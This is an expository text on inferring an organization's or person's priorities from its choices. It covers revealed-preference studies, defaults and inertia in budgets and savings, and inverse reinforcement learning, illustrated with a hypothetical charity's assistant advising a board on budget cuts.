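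In studies published in 1975 and 1976, the economist Daniel McFadden tried to infer how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) looked for an "as if" rule, one that would produce the agency's decisions whether or not anyone there consciously followed it. He tested what form of benefit-cost calculation the agency used, how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced the routes. Looking for such a rule makes sense for an agency because its decisions may come from bargaining between several parties.

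Later researchers used similar methods to estimate an agency's priorities in dollars. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) studied 242 decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about whether to ban a cancer-causing pesticide on a particular crop. They estimated how much the chance of a ban rose with the cancer risk and fell with the losses to farmers. The ratio of the two effects implies that the agency would accept about $35 million in farm losses to prevent one case of cancer among workers who applied pesticides, but only $60,000 to prevent one among people who ate the food.

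The gap could reflect officials' values, because each worker faced a much larger risk than each consumer and officials may have cared more about a small, identifiable group in serious danger. It could also reflect what officials believed about the risk to consumers. The agency's estimates for consumers assumed that farmers used the pesticide on every acre and that residues reached the legal maximum, so officials may have thought they were too high. If they thought the true risk was a tenth of the estimate, they were accepting losses of $600,000, not $60,000, for each case they expected to prevent.

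This could explain the whole gap only if officials thought the consumer estimates were nearly 600 times too high relative to those for workers. Their values therefore probably explain some of it, though both dollar figures are imprecise. Van Houtven and Cropper found in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* that the implied value of avoiding a cancer case also varied widely across EPA decisions under three different laws, so an observer should not apply one figure to everything the agency does.

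Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, studied how Swedish planners chose road and rail projects for 2010 to 2021. The projects the planners added to the main plan had average net benefits of 0.91 kronor for each krona invested, compared with 0.01 for those they left out. The planners clearly paid attention to effectiveness, but their choices implied a higher value for freight and a lower one for traffic safety than the official guidelines recommended. They may have disagreed with the official values, or distrusted the official freight model, which assumed that cheaper transport would not change how much freight people sent.

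All these calculations assume that the decision-maker responds to effectiveness, which is not always true. *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities* (Fridstrom and Elvik, 1997) found that costs and benefits had only a marginal influence on how regional officials in Norway ranked road projects. *Ranking of Regional Road Investment in Norway* (Odeck, 1996) found that the benefit-cost ratio helped explain the rankings in only four of 15 regions, and questionnaire answers raised doubts about whether the agencies understood the principles behind the ratio.

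If officials choose a little-used road without considering how many people will use it, their choice doesn't show that they care more about its users. They may have other aims. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, found that governments in Norway and Sweden tended to favor regions where they had strong electoral support. Before inferring welfare weights from the board's choices, the charity's assistant should therefore check whether the board has ever moved money in response to evidence about results.

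### Mistaken beliefs about impact

Even a board that cares about results acts on what it expects, which may be wrong. Suppose the board thought $10,000 would help 40 rural clients, but only 10 came. If the assistant put the true figure into the inequality, it would get 10 × w_r ≥ 20 × w_c and conclude that the board counts a rural client at least twice as much as a city client. With the board's estimate of 40, it could conclude only that the board counts a rural client at least half as much as a city client.

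The PROGRESA result has the same limitation. The government classified households as poor or not by income, then looked for characteristics that predicted this classification. It built the score before the trial had measured anyone's gains, so the designers probably didn't know how much more indigenous households would benefit, and we shouldn't conclude that they deliberately gave these households less weight. The implied weights are the ones that would have made the ranking right, given what the trial later found. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may have held different beliefs, and suggest that policymakers could use the results to correct the policy.

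The assistant cannot separate a board's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices alone. A board that expects a site to help 40 people and gives each a weight of 1 will make the same choices as one that expects it to help 20 and gives each a weight of 2. The assistant needs separate evidence of what the board expected, such as the targets in a grant application or the forecasts in its meeting papers. Cropper and colleagues took this approach when they used the EPA's published risk estimates, because officials had those figures when they decided. They used the estimates even where they knew these measured the wrong thing, for example because they left out the risks of whatever pesticide farmers would use instead.

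A principal's choices after a change in beliefs can be especially revealing. Suppose an evaluation finds that $10,000 helps only 15 rural clients, and the board keeps funding the rural site even though the same money would help 20 people in the city. If the board accepts the evaluation and could easily move the money, it must value helping a rural client at least 1.33 times as much as helping a city client. Its decision to continue therefore shows that it favors rural clients, which its original choice could not have shown.

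The assistant should use the board's own beliefs to predict the next budget, because the board will act on them unless someone corrects them. When advising the board, it should keep its estimate of the board's values but use the best available evidence about results. That evidence may not settle whether to keep the rural site. If the site really helps only 10 people, the board should keep it only if it values helping a rural client at least twice as much as helping a city client. The original choice showed only that the ratio was at least one half. The director needs to see the new figures, but the assistant shouldn't assume that the board would want to move the money.

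### When someone else pays

A principal may spend nothing on something they care about deeply because someone else already funds it. Suppose the charity has no budget for children's summer meals because the county already provides them to almost every child who needs them. Another $10,000 would help only five more children, but would help 20 clients at the city site. If w_k is the weight on a child and w_c the weight on a city client, spending nothing on the meals implies only that 5 × w_k ≤ 20 × w_c. The board could value a child three times as much as a city client and still be right to leave the meals to the county.

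The assistant could learn more from a year in which the county stopped paying. If $10,000 would then feed 40 children, and the board knew about the change and had time to respond but still spent nothing, then the board would value a child at most half as much as a city client. If the board started paying for meals immediately, it had probably spent nothing before because the county was paying.

Sharing costs with a partner can also distort the inference. Eliasson and Lundberg say that if only public money is limited, planners should rank projects by net benefit per krona of public money, not per krona of total cost. The charity's assistant should likewise divide by what the charity itself pays. Suppose a mobile pantry costs $100,000 and helps 60 people, and a partner will pay $80,000. The charity then helps 30 people per $10,000 of its own money, so if the board chooses the pantry over the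 city site, it values a pantry client at least two-thirds as much as a city client.

If the assistant used the full cost, it would find that $10,000 helps only six people and conclude that a pantry client counts at least 3.3 times as much. The lower figure is right if the partner would not otherwise have spent its $80,000 on something the board values.

### Working without a trial

The charity has probably never run a randomized trial, and three budget lines would be too few for the PROGRESA method. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating effects from nonexperimental data or borrowing them from similar programs in similar places. Borrowed figures will be uncertain, so the assistant should check whether its conclusion holds across the plausible range. Suppose studies of other charities suggest that $10,000 would help between 25 and 50 people at the rural site and between 15 and 30 at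 the city site. The table shows the lowest weight the board could be giving a rural client, relative to a city client, if it chose the rural site.

| | City site helps 15 | City site helps 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural site helps 25 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Rural site helps 50 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The choice shows a preference for rural clients only if the rural site is at its least effective and the city site is near its most effective. These figures are too uncertain for the assistant to report that the board favors either group.

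An assistant can also assume part of the answer and infer the rest. It could assume that everyone counts equally and ask what weights on health, income and other results would explain the board's choices. Or it could take the weights on results from outside research and ask which people the board must favor. Neither approach needs an exclusion restriction, but the assumption can determine the conclusion. When Björkegren and colleagues assumed that PROGRESA valued only one outcome and put much less weight on consumption than in their main estimate, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive. The assistant should state its assumption alongside the result.

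Some principals don't aim for the largest gains. Björkegren and colleagues point out that an employer may hire the candidates who will perform best, rather than those whose performance would improve most. If a funder judges the charity's training program by the share of graduates who find work, the program may admit people who would have found jobs anyway. An assistant that assumed the program wanted the largest gains would conclude that it cared more about helping well-qualified applicants. The assistant should instead predict each applicant's chance of having a job after the course, which it may be able to do from past records without a trial.

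The director may be able to supply the missing beliefs. By the earlier calculation from costs, the board valued one more training place about as much as 1,000 more meals. If it counts trainees and food clients equally, it must think that a place does about as much good as 1,000 meals, and the assistant can ask the director whether that sounds right. If the director answers that a place does as much good as 5,000 meals, and the rest of the board agrees, then either the board counts a given benefit to a food client five times as much as the same benefit to a trainee, or it could have divided the money better by its own standards. If the director also says that everyone counts equally, a small cut should come from food before training.

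## Checking for habit, defaults and weak self-control

The estimates so far have treated the charity's budget as something the board decided this year. Suppose the assistant finds from older budgets that food has received 60 percent of the regular money in each of the last six years. The board may have reconsidered the split every autumn and still liked it. Or it may have settled on 60 percent six years ago and approved the treasurer's updated spreadsheet ever since. In that case, the figure is evidence of what an earlier board wanted when costs were different.

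Economists call this tendency to stay put inertia. An allocation can also start without a preference behind it, when people accept a default (the option they get if they do nothing). And people sometimes spend time or money in ways they would prevent if they could.

### Defaults in savings and health plans

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) is the source of the best-known measurement. It covers a large American company that changed its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns, unless they chose otherwise. About 86 percent of those who joined the company in the following year took part, compared with 49 percent of those who had joined in the year before. Roughly three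 in five of the newer participants kept both the 3 percent rate and the money market fund, a combination hardly anyone had chosen before the change. An observer who saw only the accounts might have mistakenly concluded that the newer employees were much more cautious.

A randomized experiment rules out that explanation more firmly. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. After further experiments, Blumenstock and his coauthors attributed most of the effect to the mental effort of comparing savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks.

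People are less likely to stay with a default that is far from what they want. Laibson, Madrian and Choi report that a year after joining a plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12 percent of pay, only a quarter of employees were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Leaving a default takes effort, so it is better evidence of a preference than staying.

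Inertia can also preserve a choice that was once deliberate. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), the economist Benjamin Handel describes a firm that raised the premium for its most comprehensive health plan. Employees who joined that year were much less likely to choose the plan than those who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it and would keep it by doing nothing. The two groups, of about 1,500 people each, were almost identical demographically. Handel estimated that inertia cost employees $2,032 a year on average, after allowing for their health risks and dislike of risk.

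That average depends on a model of what each employee should have wanted, but a result in Handel's full study (2013), *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, does not. For some employees, the price change made their old plan worse than another plan no matter how much medical care they needed. Only about one in ten of them switched the following year.

### How small an obstacle can be

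People may leave money in the wrong place for years without a strong reason. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a British survey, and found that a switching cost of about $250 could explain this behavior. Earlier studies had put the cost in the thousands. Choukhmane explains that workers who don't enroll today can make up for it by saving more later, so waiting costs them little. If staying at the default costs an employee $20 a month and they expect to leave the job within a year, they expect to lose at most $240 by ignoring a form that would take $250 worth of effort.

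The same catching up makes defaults matter less over time. Choukhmane found that they had large effects on saving after 12 months but only modest ones after 36. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Smaller than We Thought?* that automatic enrollment raises saving by only 0.6 percent of income in the long run, partly because many people withdraw the money when they change jobs. Defaults therefore distort recent allocations most. But employees have a personal stake in catching up, while a charity's board members may have no similar reason to revisit an old budget line.

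We can recover some of what people prefer by comparing groups that face different defaults. Choukhmane and de Silva (2023), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, compared employees whose retirement money went by default into a money market fund with colleagues who joined after the default changed to a fund containing stocks. Within a year, 42 percent of the first group had moved into stocks, so at least 42 percent preferred to own some. In the second group, 5 percent had moved out of stocks, so at most 95 percent did.

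To narrow this range, we have to assume something about the people who did nothing. If they have the same preferences as the people who acted, about 42/(42 + 5), or 89 percent, prefer stocks. With a fuller set of assumptions, Choukhmane and de Silva estimate 94 percent.

Choukhmane and de Silva also show that ignoring inertia distorts estimates of risk aversion. A model without inertia gave a risk aversion above 18 for employees who had to opt in, which describes someone who would pay a great deal to avoid a small gamble, but below 2 for employees with the stock default. Once the model included a cost of about $200 for changing investments, a risk aversion of about 2 fit both groups. In a 2024 version of the paper, they estimated a risk aversion of 2.5 and a cost of $160.

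### Budgets that start from last year's

Organizations have a default too, because most of them base each budget on the previous one. *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky, 1966) compared simple rules with the requests and appropriations of over half of the US government's non-defense agencies from 1947 to 1963. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed percentage of what it received last year, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request, with some random variation in each. An agency that received $100 million might ask for 110 percent of that and get 95 percent of its request, or $104.5 million. Rules of this kind, which stayed the same for years at a time, came close to the actual totals.

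This is good evidence that last year's budget predicts this year's, but weaker evidence that nobody was choosing. The totals would also have grown smoothly if Congress had considered every agency afresh each year with the same priorities and in similar circumstances. The charity's six identical shares are ambiguous in the same way.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the speed of adjustment. Suppose the board closes only a fraction k of the gap each year between food's current share, s, and the share it would now choose, s*:

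next year's share = s + k(s* − s)

If food's share falls from 60 to 57 percent in a year, a board that adjusts fully (k = 1) wants 57 percent. A board that closes half the gap each year (k = 0.5) wants 54 percent, and one that closes a fifth (k = 0.2) wants 45 percent. The fall indicates that the board wants a smaller share for food at any of these speeds, but the assistant can't work out how much smaller without separate evidence about k, such as how long past decisions took to show up fully in the budget.

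Organizations may also divide money evenly because even division is easy. Earlier researchers had noticed that firms with several businesses tend to subsidize weak divisions with money from strong ones, and blamed conflicts between headquarters and division managers. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) argue that these subsidies are part of a broader tendency to spread capital evenly across a firm's divisions. If so, an allocation depends partly on how the firm is split into divisions.

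A modest tendency of this kind could change how we read the charity's budget. Suppose the board splits 30 percent of its money evenly across the three budget lines without thinking about it, and divides the other 70 percent by its priorities. Each line then gets 10 percent of the budget by default. Advocacy gets only 10 percent in total, so none of its money would reflect a priority. Food's 60 percent would include 50 of the 70 points that the board divided by priority, or 71 percent of them. The raw shares would understate how much the board favors food and overstate how much it favors advocacy.

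### Time and self-control

People often know that they are spending time on something they would rather not do. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tracked how long about 2,000 American adults spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. They offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour cut from their average daily use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments ended they still used their phones 19 minutes a day less. Past use therefore seems to increase present use, which is what habit means here.

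The experimenters also gave some participants a tool for limiting their future screen time, but did not pay them to use it. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Someone who expects to use their phone exactly as much as they want has no reason to set a limit. Allcott and his coauthors fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or about 47 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours. People who join a study of phone use may worry about it more than others do, so the figure could be too high for the general public.

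Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how impulsive behaviour can mislead a system that treats time spent as a sign of liking. In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item in a feed triggers the impulsive side, the person carries on automatically; otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue.

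In a simplified model, a person scrolling a feed continues automatically after each item with probability p. Once they start, they see 1/(1 − p) items on average before they have a chance to reflect, which is two items if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9. The feed with the higher p gets five times as much attention per visit even if the person enjoys its items no more, so a system that maximized time spent would supply the feed that is harder to stop.

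The charity's director could have the same problem with work. Suppose the director spends ten hours a week answering messages in the food program's group chat. An assistant that counted only the hours could overestimate how much the food program matters to the director, because messages arrive all day and each takes only a minute to answer, whereas writing to a legislator requires setting aside an afternoon. If the director asks the assistant to mute the chat until four o'clock, that request is better evidence of the director's priorities than the ten hours.

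### Checking the food line

The assistant can check the charity's records for inertia in several ways, each of which compares the board's usual decision with one less influenced by habit.

One way to check for habit is to look at newcomers, as Handel did. Suppose the charity opened a branch in a neighboring town two years ago, and a new committee there drew up a budget from scratch. If the branch gives 45 percent to food and the main office gives 60, habit may account for some of the difference. The comparison is weaker if the towns differ, for example if the neighboring town has less hunger or another food bank. New members of the main board are a poorer comparison, because they see last year's budget before they vote and may take it as advice from people who know more.

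Changes in an allocation usually reveal more about priorities than the allocation itself. Suppose the charity received an unrestricted bequest of $100,000 three years ago, and the board gave $30,000 of it to food, $60,000 to training and $10,000 to advocacy. Food would have received $60,000 under the old shares, so the board wanted to expand training faster than food. If the board had divided the bequest 60, 30 and 10, the assistant would have learned little, because many organizations give every department its usual share of any increase. The assistant should also check whether the board had to spend the bequest on something temporary. A board might choose training because an extra class can end after a year, while families come to rely on extra food.

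A forced choice removes the option of doing nothing. Suppose the warehouse lease ran out last year, and the board spent two meetings comparing the warehouse with a building half its size before renewing. The renewal is good evidence that the board still wanted to distribute food on roughly the present scale. The evidence would be weaker if moving would have cost $80,000, since the board might have renewed only to avoid the expense.

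The response to costs is harder to interpret. Suppose the price of a meal rose from $2.50 to $3 over the six years, while training costs and food's share of the budget stayed constant. As we saw with GARP, constant shares are as consistent with someone copying an old spreadsheet as with Cobb–Douglas priorities. If the share had changed, someone must have been paying attention. Since it didn't, the assistant needs other evidence, perhaps a discussion of meal prices in the minutes.

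Relabelling budget lines can expose even splitting. In the earlier example, the board divided 30 percent of its money evenly across three lines. If the accountant then splits food into "warehouse" and "home delivery", food has two of four lines. Its portion of the evenly split money rises from 10 to 15 percent of the budget, and its total share rises from 60 to 65 percent. Food would gain $50,000, the size of the cut the director wants, even though the charity's work hasn't changed.

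An assistant can look for a change of headings in old accounts, or openly ask the director to divide the same sum under two sets of headings. If food's share stayed at 60 percent when the headings changed, the board probably doesn't split money evenly among the headings. But it may still be copying last year's totals, which new headings wouldn't affect.

Given these hypothetical findings, the assistant has fairly good evidence that the board still wants a large food program, and some evidence that it now values another dollar of training more than another dollar of food. The evidence that 60 percent is a current choice is poor. If the cut had to be based on the record alone, food would be a better place to start than training. The checks show almost nothing about advocacy, which has the smallest budget line and got its usual share of the bequest.

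### Habits worth keeping

Subtracting everything that looks like inertia would be a mistake, because people can have good reasons to leave an allocation alone. One reason is that deciding takes time and effort. Suppose the board has Cobb–Douglas priorities and divides $900,000 between food and training, with $600,000 for food. Its priorities then shift, and its ideal spending on food falls to $540,000. By its new standards, keeping the old split for a year is only as bad as losing about $8,700, because the last dollars in each program are worth nearly the same. If the ideal had moved by half as much, the loss would be about $2,200.

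A thorough budget review could easily cost $10,000 in staff and board time, so the board might be right to leave the split alone this year even though $60,000 is in the wrong place. In that case, an unchanged budget shows that the board expected to gain less from a review than it would cost, and the assistant should treat 60 percent as the middle of a range. Once an assistant can do most of the review cheaply, the board has less reason to keep the old split.

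A board may also want steadiness because families plan around a weekly parcel, suppliers give better prices to regular buyers, and a small change is easier to reverse than a large one. Some rules protect people from their own later decisions, as the screen-time limits did. A board that has promised to keep food at 60 percent may be guarding against its weakness for fashionable new projects. That promise is better evidence of what the board values than the projects it would otherwise have funded.

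The studies of defaults give some reason to doubt that steadiness explains most inertia. If employees liked keeping whatever they had, those who started in the money market fund should have left it about as rarely as those who started in stocks left theirs, but the money market group left about eight times as often. The employees in Handel's study also seem to have gained nothing by keeping a plan that was worse for them in every case, except avoiding the trouble of switching.

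For the charity, the assistant can ask whether the board chose the 60 percent share for food deliberately, whether members defend it when reminded of it, and whether they would restore it if a clerical error changed it. Even if they would restore it, they may care more about stability than about food, and in that case they would be just as unwilling to cut training or advocacy suddenly. The assistant can't settle this from spending alone, because the budget can look the same whether the board is repeating a mistake out of habit or likes the habit.

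### When priorities really change

The opposite error is to treat every old budget as equally relevant when the board has changed its mind. Inertia keeps the allocation the same when costs or results change, while a change in priorities moves it even though costs, results and restrictions have stayed the same. The two can also occur together. A board that changed its mind four years ago may have moved money only when the director retired, so a sudden jump in the budget can be the late effect of a gradual change.

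Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, offers a way to estimate priorities that move. This form of inverse optimization allows a different objective in each period. It chooses the whole path of priorities that minimizes

Σ (misfit in period t) + λ Σ (change in priorities from period t − 1 to t)

A large λ heavily penalizes changes in priorities, so the estimates barely move between periods. If λ is 0, the method fits each period separately, and every small fluctuation in the budget appears as a change in priorities.

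Suppose food's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, and we treat each year's share as a noisy measure of the board's priority for food. With squared errors and no penalty on change (λ = 0), the estimated priorities are 60 and 50. With λ = 1 they are 56.7 and 53.3, and with a very large λ they are both 55. If the penalty uses the square of each change, one jump of ten points adds 100, while ten steps of one point add 10 in total, so the estimates tend to turn a sudden change into a gradual one. If it uses the absolute size, both add 10. An assistant that expects a new director to change things abruptly should use the absolute size.

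The formula needs the complete record, so Cha tested a related method that adjusts its previous estimate slightly after each new allocation. The tests used two simulated settings, one dividing several resources and the other dispatching supplies through a network. In both, priorities drifted, observations contained errors and a sudden shock occurred. Cha compared the method with one that assumed fixed priorities and one that estimated each period separately. In the table, a movement of 1 means the estimates moved as much as the true priorities did.

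| Method | Average error, resources | Average error, network | Movement, resources | Movement, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priorities | 1.78 | 3.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Each period separately | 1.30 | 3.08 | 57.9 | 94.9 |
| Gradual adjustment | 1.32 | 2.51 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

In the resource setting, estimating each period separately was as accurate on average as gradual adjustment, but the estimates moved 58 times as much as the real priorities. An assistant that worked this way would keep telling the director that the board's priorities had changed. Gradual adjustment avoided this, though its error in the network setting was still large given that each of the three weights could only lie between 0 and 2.

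It also recovered slowly from shocks. In separate tests, after the largest shock, it took about 146 periods to recover in the resource setting and had not recovered within 200 in the network setting. Taking 146 periods might be acceptable for a weekly calendar, where that is a little under three years, but it is useless for annual budgets.

Cha's method also assumes that each allocation is the best one for that period's priorities, apart from random error. If the treasurer copied last year's percentages, the board's priorities would appear perfectly stable even if they had changed. The assistant therefore has to check whether budgets were carried over out of habit before it tries to track changes in priorities. With six annual budgets, it will learn more by checking whether different records agree. If advocacy rises from 10 to 14 percent of the budget while its costs stay the same, the charity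 hires its first full-time campaigner, and the director's calendar fills with meetings at the state legislature, the board has probably changed its priorities, and the assistant should give the older budgets less weight. If only the budget share rises, and it is an election year, the assistant should wait for the next budget before concluding that priorities have changed.

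## Choosing an assumption about mistakes and motives

To judge how much of the charity's food budget came from habit, the assistant had to assume something about how the board chooses. Every inference from choices to goals needs such an assumption, because different goals combined with different mistakes can lead to the same choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning is computer scientists' term for inferring goals from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a score for how good each result is, and a system learns to act so that its total score is high. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and infers the reward. As Skalse and Abate explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), some researchers do this to imitate an expert and others to find out what someone wants. For imitation,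 the inferred reward can differ from the expert's real goals as long as the copying works. The charity's assistant needs the real goals because it has to propose a cut that the board has never made.

To infer priorities from choices, we need a model of how people choose. The simplest is that they always pick the best option. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, is that they make random mistakes but pick better options more often. If option a has a score of Q(a), the chance of choosing it is proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose the director has one free afternoon in each of 35 weeks, and spends 20 of them at food sites, 10 with trainees and 5 on advocacy. With β set to 1, the gap between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often each was chosen. Food therefore scores ln 2, or about 0.69, above training, and training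 scores the same amount above advocacy.

This model treats 15 of the 35 afternoons as mistakes. An assistant that corrected them would send the director to a food site every week. But the director may think advocacy needs exactly five afternoons, in which case none of those five was a mistake.

### Three directors with one budget

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy is compatible with any reward, because we can always define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

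At the charity, any of these directors could have written the current budget:

| Director | Goals | Way of choosing | What a helpful assistant would cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Values food highly | Picks the best budget by those goals | Whatever does least harm to those goals |
| Contrary | The exact opposite | Picks the worst budget by those goals | Whatever the careful director would most want to keep |
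| Copying | None | Repeats last year's budget | Anything |

The contrary director ranks all possible budgets in the reverse of the careful director's order but picks the lowest-ranked one, so both directors give food $600,000.

A change in costs could distinguish the copying director from the careful one, who would probably respond to it. But no observation could distinguish the careful director from one who values nothing and follows a rule book listing what the careful director would do in every circumstance. When the evidence is merely incomplete, seeing choices under new prices or limits can narrow the range of possible goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

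An assistant that only had to forecast the next budget wouldn't need to separate the director's mistakes from the director's motives, since explanations that fit the whole policy make the same forecasts. The distinction matters when the assistant acts on the director's behalf. Without an assumption about the planner, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out.

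### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The contrary director is about as simple an explanation as the careful one if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The program for the contrary director needs only two extra minus signs, one on the goals and one on the way of choosing. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, by this measure, therefore gives little reason to reject the contrary director, though most people would find it absurd.

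The director with the rule book has an even simpler description. Any program that describes a person's goals and way of choosing can also generate that person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The rule-book director's program contains the policy and almost nothing else, so it is among the shortest possible. The same is true of the program for a director who chooses perfectly and whose only goal is to do exactly what they do.

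A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Describing those people's real preferences would require a separate correction for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture. The point about minus signs doesn't depend on it, and holds in any programming language that can reverse a sign with little code.

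They conclude that we need a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about goals or ways of choosing that we can't deduce from observations alone. One example is that the board is trying to achieve its goals. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help reveal their motives, but interpreting that evidence also takes assumptions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand, and calls rather than folds. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. We could tell which if we knew whether she was calculating from the cards or watching Bob.

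The minutes of a board meeting can provide similar evidence. If members spent an hour comparing local hunger figures, they probably weren't copying last year's budget. The assistant still has to assume that the minutes mean what they seem to mean and that the discussion wasn't staged for the auditors.

### Assumptions people share

People infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say this shows that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Most of us presumably assume that other people have goals somewhat like our own and usually try to achieve them. If the charity misses its target for meals, nobody concludes that it wanted people to go hungry. These assumptions are enough to dismiss the contrary director.

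Assuming that people try to achieve their goals doesn't settle the cases an assistant will face. If the board keeps food at 60 percent, one reader may see a habit and another a wish for stability, though both make that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

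A more practical reply is to measure people's mistakes in tasks where we already know the goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. But if we can take the reward as known, we can estimate the person's beliefs about what each choice will do. For example, we can estimate a server's beliefs if we take the reward to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

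*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea more broadly. They train a model on examples of behavior paired with the goals behind it, so that it learns to infer goals directly from behavior without any theory of how people choose. They prove that with enough examples, no method could do better on average. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The guarantee applies only if new behavior comes from the same distribution as the examples, with the same mix of tasks and the same kinds of mistakes.

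The charity's assistant could try something similar with the treasurer's purchases. Suppose that on ten occasions when the rice contract came up for renewal, another supplier offered the same rice for less, and the treasurer switched twice. If the only goal was cheap rice, the treasurer took a fifth of the chances to improve. The assistant could then assume that the board closes a fifth of the gap between its actual and ideal budgets each year, and use that rate to interpret any change in food's share. But the board may take more care over its budget than the treasurer takes over rice. The treasurer may also have stayed with the old supplier because it kept delivering during a flood, in which case the assistant was wrong to assume that cheap rice was the only goal.

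### Predicting a choice and judging what is good for the chooser

Even if we could predict every choice someone would make, we might not know what would be good for them. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) describes a person who can keep a sum of money or share it equally with a partner, and who shares it to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happier if someone else made them keep all the money, because they would then have it without the guilt. We couldn't learn this by asking them whether to decide for themselves or have that outcome imposed, because choosing to have it imposed could bring the guilt back.

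Bernheim also gives a formula for well-being in which this problem is complete:

u = f(x) − α[max g − g(x)]

Here f(x) is the part of well-being that comes from option x itself, g(x) is how virtuous the option is, and max g is the virtue of the best option available. The term in brackets is how far the person falls short, and α is how much guilt they feel about it. If α is very large, the person always picks the most virtuous option. Their choices are consistent and reveal g. But because they never fall short, they never feel guilty, and their well-being is f(x), which has no influence on their choices.

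Suppose the charity's director goes to every volunteer's retirement party out of guilt. An assistant could confidently predict that the director will attend the next one without knowing whether the director would be relieved if it clashed with a board meeting.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every model of choice is at best approximately right, so an assistant needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred goals. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality reduced the accuracy of the inferred goals far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward because they couldn't see the alternative. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the nearby reward was not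 much worse than the other. Similarly, if the charity's board looks only one year ahead, it will put too little into training that pays off in three. A reader who assumes the board looks further ahead will conclude that it cares little about trainees.

Skalse and Abate study the worst case. They prove that if the observer has the wrong discount factor γ, even by a tiny amount, the inferred reward can be very different from the true one. The discount factor is how much a benefit counts if it arrives one period later, so at γ = 0.9 it counts 90 percent as much as the same benefit now. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The inferred and true rewards can be about 0.5 or more apart. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated, though by their formula completely unrelated rewards would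 be about 0.71 apart.

The trouble comes from gains and losses that cancel out. If the director's γ is 0.90 but the assistant assumes 0.91, the assistant could infer that the director gains 910,000 points when a campaigner starts a one-year post and loses 1,000,000 when the campaigner leaves. At 0.91, the later loss counts as 910,000 today, so the points cancel and the explanation fits the record as well as one without them. At 0.90, the loss counts as only 900,000, leaving a net gain of 10,000 points per campaigner. An assistant that planned with these points and the correct γ would spend everything it could on campaigners. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior alone can't determine a reward because canceling terms like these can be added to it.

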